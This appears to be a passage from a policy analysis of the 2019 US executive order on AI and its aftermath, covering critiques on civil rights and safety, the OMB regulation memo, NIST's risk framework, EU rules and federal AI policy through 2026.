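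Two months later, on 22 June, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the legal foundation WLF (2026) that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department's delay had also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which could not start its own task until Commerce published its list. The Federal Trade Commission issued only a proposed policy statement on 1 July, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). It was almost four months late, and the FTC (2026) invited comments on it until the end of the month.

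The Justice Department had the easiest of these tasks because it could create a task force without reaching a legal conclusion about any particular state law. Using the task force was harder. In mid-June, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that the White House had given no sign of suing a state over AI or withholding money. Jung credits the task force with a victory in Colorado in April, but the department had joined a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had already brought. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its AI law the day the department joined.

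Naming an agency and setting a date does not guarantee that the work gets done, especially when the task is legally difficult, but it makes delay easier to spot. Axios could report the missed deadlines of 2026 within about six weeks. Outsiders could not tell which agencies were late with their Agency AI Plans, because nobody had published a list of the agencies that owed one.

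## Did it neglect civil rights, ethics and safety?

The order refers to rights often but briefly. The White House text mentions civil liberties seven times, usually next to privacy and "American values", and calls on NIST to plan for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. It defines none of these terms. The words "discrimination", "bias", "fairness", "ethics" and "civil rights" never appear, and "equity" appears only in the legal boilerplate at the end. "Safety" appears three times, always in passages about access to federal data, models or computing.

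The missing words matter because civil liberties are mainly freedoms that the state must respect, such as privacy and free speech, while civil rights also cover equal treatment by employers, lenders and landlords. If a company's hiring software unfairly rejects black applicants, a promise to protect civil liberties does not clearly apply.

Critics complained that the Initiative offered no protection against discriminatory or opaque systems and emphasized removing barriers over making rules. Some have also faulted it for ignoring long-term safety, but very few did so at the time.

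### Discriminatory and opaque systems

EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, responded on the day Trump signed the order with *White House Executive Order on AI Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* (2019). It proposed EPIC's own Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed, as the basis for a law to reduce bias in algorithms. In a statement to the Senate, EPIC (2020) said that it and several scientific societies had petitioned the White House in 2018 for a public process for making AI policy. The order partly granted this by requiring public comment on OMB's draft memo.

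Technology executives were more worried about the plan to open up government data. Dustin Hillard of the security company eSentire warned in TechTarget's *Trump's AI executive order glosses over data privacy, funding* (2019) that algorithms might eventually identify people in data that had seemed anonymous. An agency can follow the privacy instructions in section 5 carefully and still release data that can be used to identify people a few years later, and by then it can't take the data back.

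Amnesty International's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020), sent to OMB, gives the most concrete examples of discrimination. It cites ProPublica's finding that software used in several states to predict reoffending was highly discriminatory, a finding the software's maker disputed. It also cites a simulation in which researchers ran a replica of a predictive policing program on crime data from Oakland. Police had recorded more crime in areas with more black residents, so the program sent more officers there. The officers made more arrests, and those arrests fed into the next predictions.

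Amnesty wanted regular audits and a right to challenge automated decisions. Its examples are good evidence of the danger but weaker evidence against the Initiative, because states and cities run most American police forces and courts, and federal regulators have little authority over them.

The criticism is stronger when applied to private companies. EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue, which sells AI recruitment tools, failed to meet basic standards for automated decisions. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them, or why, will find it hard to use the law against discrimination in hiring. This weakens a possible defense of the order, that such discrimination was already illegal and an executive order can't change that.

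### The OMB regulation memo

The Initiative's most detailed policy on these questions came from OMB, which published a draft in January 2020, took comments until 13 March and issued the final version late, in November. OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) gives agencies ten principles to consider when deciding whether and how to regulate AI outside the federal government.

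| Principle | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable AI and address risks to privacy, rights and safety |
| Public participation | Let people comment at every stage of making a rule |
| Scientific integrity | Use good evidence and be open about a system's weaknesses |
| Risk assessment | Decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all |
| Benefits and costs | Compare AI with whatever it would replace |
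| Flexibility | Set goals for performance, not technical designs |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Consider whether AI would increase or reduce unlawful discrimination |
| Disclosure and transparency | Consider whether people need to know that AI is in use |
| Safety and security | Encourage attention to safety from design to operation |
| Interagency coordination | Share experience and keep policies consistent |

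The memo covered fairness and discrimination, which the order had left out. But agencies only have to consider the principles, and the memo encourages them to show restraint in regulating. They must avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". If existing rules are enough, or a new rule's costs would outweigh its benefits, an agency can do nothing or choose a non-regulatory option. The memo suggests sector-specific guidance, pilot programmes with waivers from existing rules, voluntary industry standards, and voluntary risk-management frameworks.

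The White House could enforce this restraint. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Issues Guiding Principles for AI* reports that the White House science office announced that agencies proposing AI regulations would have to show they followed the principles. Agencies that proposed no regulations didn't have to show this, so the procedure favoured inaction, even though several of the principles are fairly balanced.

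The final memo is a little friendlier to regulation than OMB's *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. OMB added that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete, that privacy might require regulation, and that people could use AI in ways that break anti-discrimination laws. But it also added a warning against harming innovation through mandates on companies. It did not adopt Amnesty's proposals for an explicit right to remedy and for human rights impact assessments.

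### The case for a light touch

OMB's best argument is that regulators should compare AI with what it replaces. In its memo, OMB reasons that the rules should presumably allow an AI system that lowers the risk people would otherwise face. Lending software with some racial bias might still be better than a more biased loan officer. OMB also thought that rules prescribing technical designs would soon be out of date because AI was changing so fast.

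The White House science office argued on economic grounds that "[o]verly burdensome regulations do not stop innovation—they just move it overseas" (quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New Executive Order Drives Federal AI Strategy*). Industry groups, which represent companies that would have to follow any new rules, largely agreed. Business Roundtable told OMB that its members strongly supported a framework that encouraged innovation, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) praised the administration's leadership.

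American Action Forum's *Comments regarding “Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications”* (2020) argued for "soft law", such as guidance and voluntary standards, which agencies can usually revise faster than binding rules. The think tank made an exception for catastrophic harms.

Erik Brynjolfsson told O'Brien that the West needs technological strength to support its values, because China sees surveillance, privacy and democracy very differently. He also wanted policymakers to think hard about the ethics of how they used the technology.

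Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) and a group of researchers replied to OMB that regulation and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". OMB partly agreed, accepting in its final memo that a rule that reduces accidents can help the AI industry by increasing trust.

Comparing AI with the system it replaces is a sensible test, but it requires knowing how often each fails and who is harmed. Voluntary measures do not require companies to collect or publish that information, so a light-touch regulator might never be able to apply the test.

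### The government's own AI

The memo does not cover the federal government's own use of AI, although federal agencies decide who gets benefits and who crosses the border. In its comments on the draft, EPIC (2020) asked OMB to include government uses. It also wanted bans on secret profiling and on "unitary scoring", in which a government gives each person a single general-purpose score.

OMB kept the exclusion, but about two weeks after the final memo Trump signed Executive Order 13960. It set nine principles for federal AI, including that it must be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and accountable. Unlike the 2019 order, it expressly mentions civil rights. But it excludes military and national security systems, and nobody can enforce it in court. It relied for accountability mainly on agencies' lists of their AI uses, which were not always complete. The order's principles therefore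 filled the gap for civilian agencies, but in practice it was only partly filled.

Agencies now have stricter rules. In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced a Biden-era memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before they use it. Where appropriate, they must also offer people human review and a chance to appeal. These rules are fairly close to the remedy Amnesty had asked for, but they cover only the government's own systems.

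### Long-term safety

*FLI February, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) mentioned the order only in the headline of a *Daily Mail* article listed among its press mentions. It did not criticise the order for ignoring long-term safety, though the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, was an obvious candidate to do so. The newsletter covered podcasts, a summit and the collapse of a nuclear treaty.

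The clearest warning came in June 2019, in a joint reply to a request from NIST (2019) for advice on its standards plan. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), writing with researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that "increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks". They argued that the market would not produce enough safety standards. Companies adopt standards when customers, insurers or courts reward them for it, and those rewards are weak for basic safety research.

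The groups wanted the government to fund this research and proposed several standards. For example, researchers could follow a checklist before implementing a system, recording exactly what it should do and how they had made it robust. Designers of AI agents could also declare which side effects (unintended changes an agent causes while pursuing its goal) they had considered.

This was advice more than criticism, and the groups welcomed the planned standards strategy. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity were more critical in their next submission, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). They asked NIST to delete a sentence in its draft that left it "up to system owners to determine what risks they are willing to accept", because other people bear the risks too. They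 also wanted NIST to count fairness and accountability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

OMB's draft memo called "strong" or "general" AI "more theoretical" and put it out of scope, including systems that could improve their own cognitive abilities. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, by contrast, suggested that narrow AI, which does one specialised task, raised no new regulatory issues, while the regulation of general AI was "an important policy issue".

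The final memo dropped the exclusion but still focused on narrow AI. Its appendix briefly describes what researchers call the alignment problem. OMB warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". OMB also said agencies should consider what methods exist to control higher-risk systems when they fail.

The order's omission of AI safety looks worse now than it did then. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs, three days after Trump signed the order. Still, the June submission could already cite AI safety research published in 2016, so adding a line about funding such research would not have taken unusual foresight.

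### The Pentagon and Europe

The Pentagon published a summary of its own AI strategy on 12 February 2019, one day after the president's order. It described the strategy as "in close alignment" with the order, according to MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI*. Paul Scharre told CNAS he was encouraged that military ethics and AI safety were a major part of the strategy, though he thought it could not be carried out without enough funding. A year later the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for military AI, including one on minimising unintended bias.

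The Trump administration did address ethics in the Pentagon's AI strategy. The Pentagon probably found the subject easier because it was writing about systems it would use itself, while the White House worried about slowing down private companies. The strategy's idea of safety was limited to reliable and secure military systems, and did not include the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Amnesty wanted.

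The European Union also started with ethics, in guidelines that an independent expert group published in April 2019. The guidelines include a checklist for developers that covers fairness, transparency, accountability, human oversight and technical safety, among other topics. It includes a question about who the human in control is and when that person can intervene. The guidelines were voluntary, so in 2019 Europe differed from the United States more in the issues it discussed than in its requirements for companies.

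The legal difference came later, with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and sets binding requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Supporters of light regulation can point to the cost of compliance, but the Act lets regulators demand evidence, a power the American memo did not create.

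### From the standards plan to NIST's framework

The order's standards clause was more influential than its modest wording suggests. OMB told agencies to use NIST's plan when they took part in standards work. Congress then went further in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, requiring NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* described this framework as a "critical capstone" to NIST's earlier work. In its comments on the first draft, the institute raised catastrophic risks and the management of general-purpose systems, so by then long-term safety was a regular part of the discussion.

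NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibilities), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide how to respond). Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include safety, transparency and the management of harmful bias. Under the framework, developers should safely stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks.

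The framework addresses many of the complaints about the order's content, but it is voluntary. Congress deserves more credit for it than the order, which only required a plan. Still, the plan gave NIST about a year and a half of practice before Congress gave it the larger job.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has kept the light-touch approach to private AI and become more hostile to regulation by others. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) is titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which is similar to the 2019 objective of reducing barriers to AI.

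Even the campaign against state AI laws has a precedent in the 2020 memo, which allowed agencies to act against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws in some circumstances. The order of December 2025 made this a central aim. Human Rights Watch objected in *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) that the administration wanted to dismantle existing protections before it had defined a federal replacement.

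Presidential policy did address bias, but not in the way civil rights groups had wanted. A July 2025 order restricts which language models the government can buy, to keep out what the administration considers ideological bias. This is a considerable constraint on companies that sell to the government. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, answered that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. That month's AI Action Plan also called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework.

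Safety policy changed further in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had postponed it in May because, he told reporters in Axios' *AI+ Government*, he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way" of the American lead. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order sets up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. It places the most capable models under a voluntary framework that gives the government early access for trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models.

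In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order as an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Nicholas Leiserson, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, called it necessary but insufficient. The federal government now treats the most advanced models as a security problem, which the 2019 order did not. But the tests described in the White House summary cover hacking, not discrimination or the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended.
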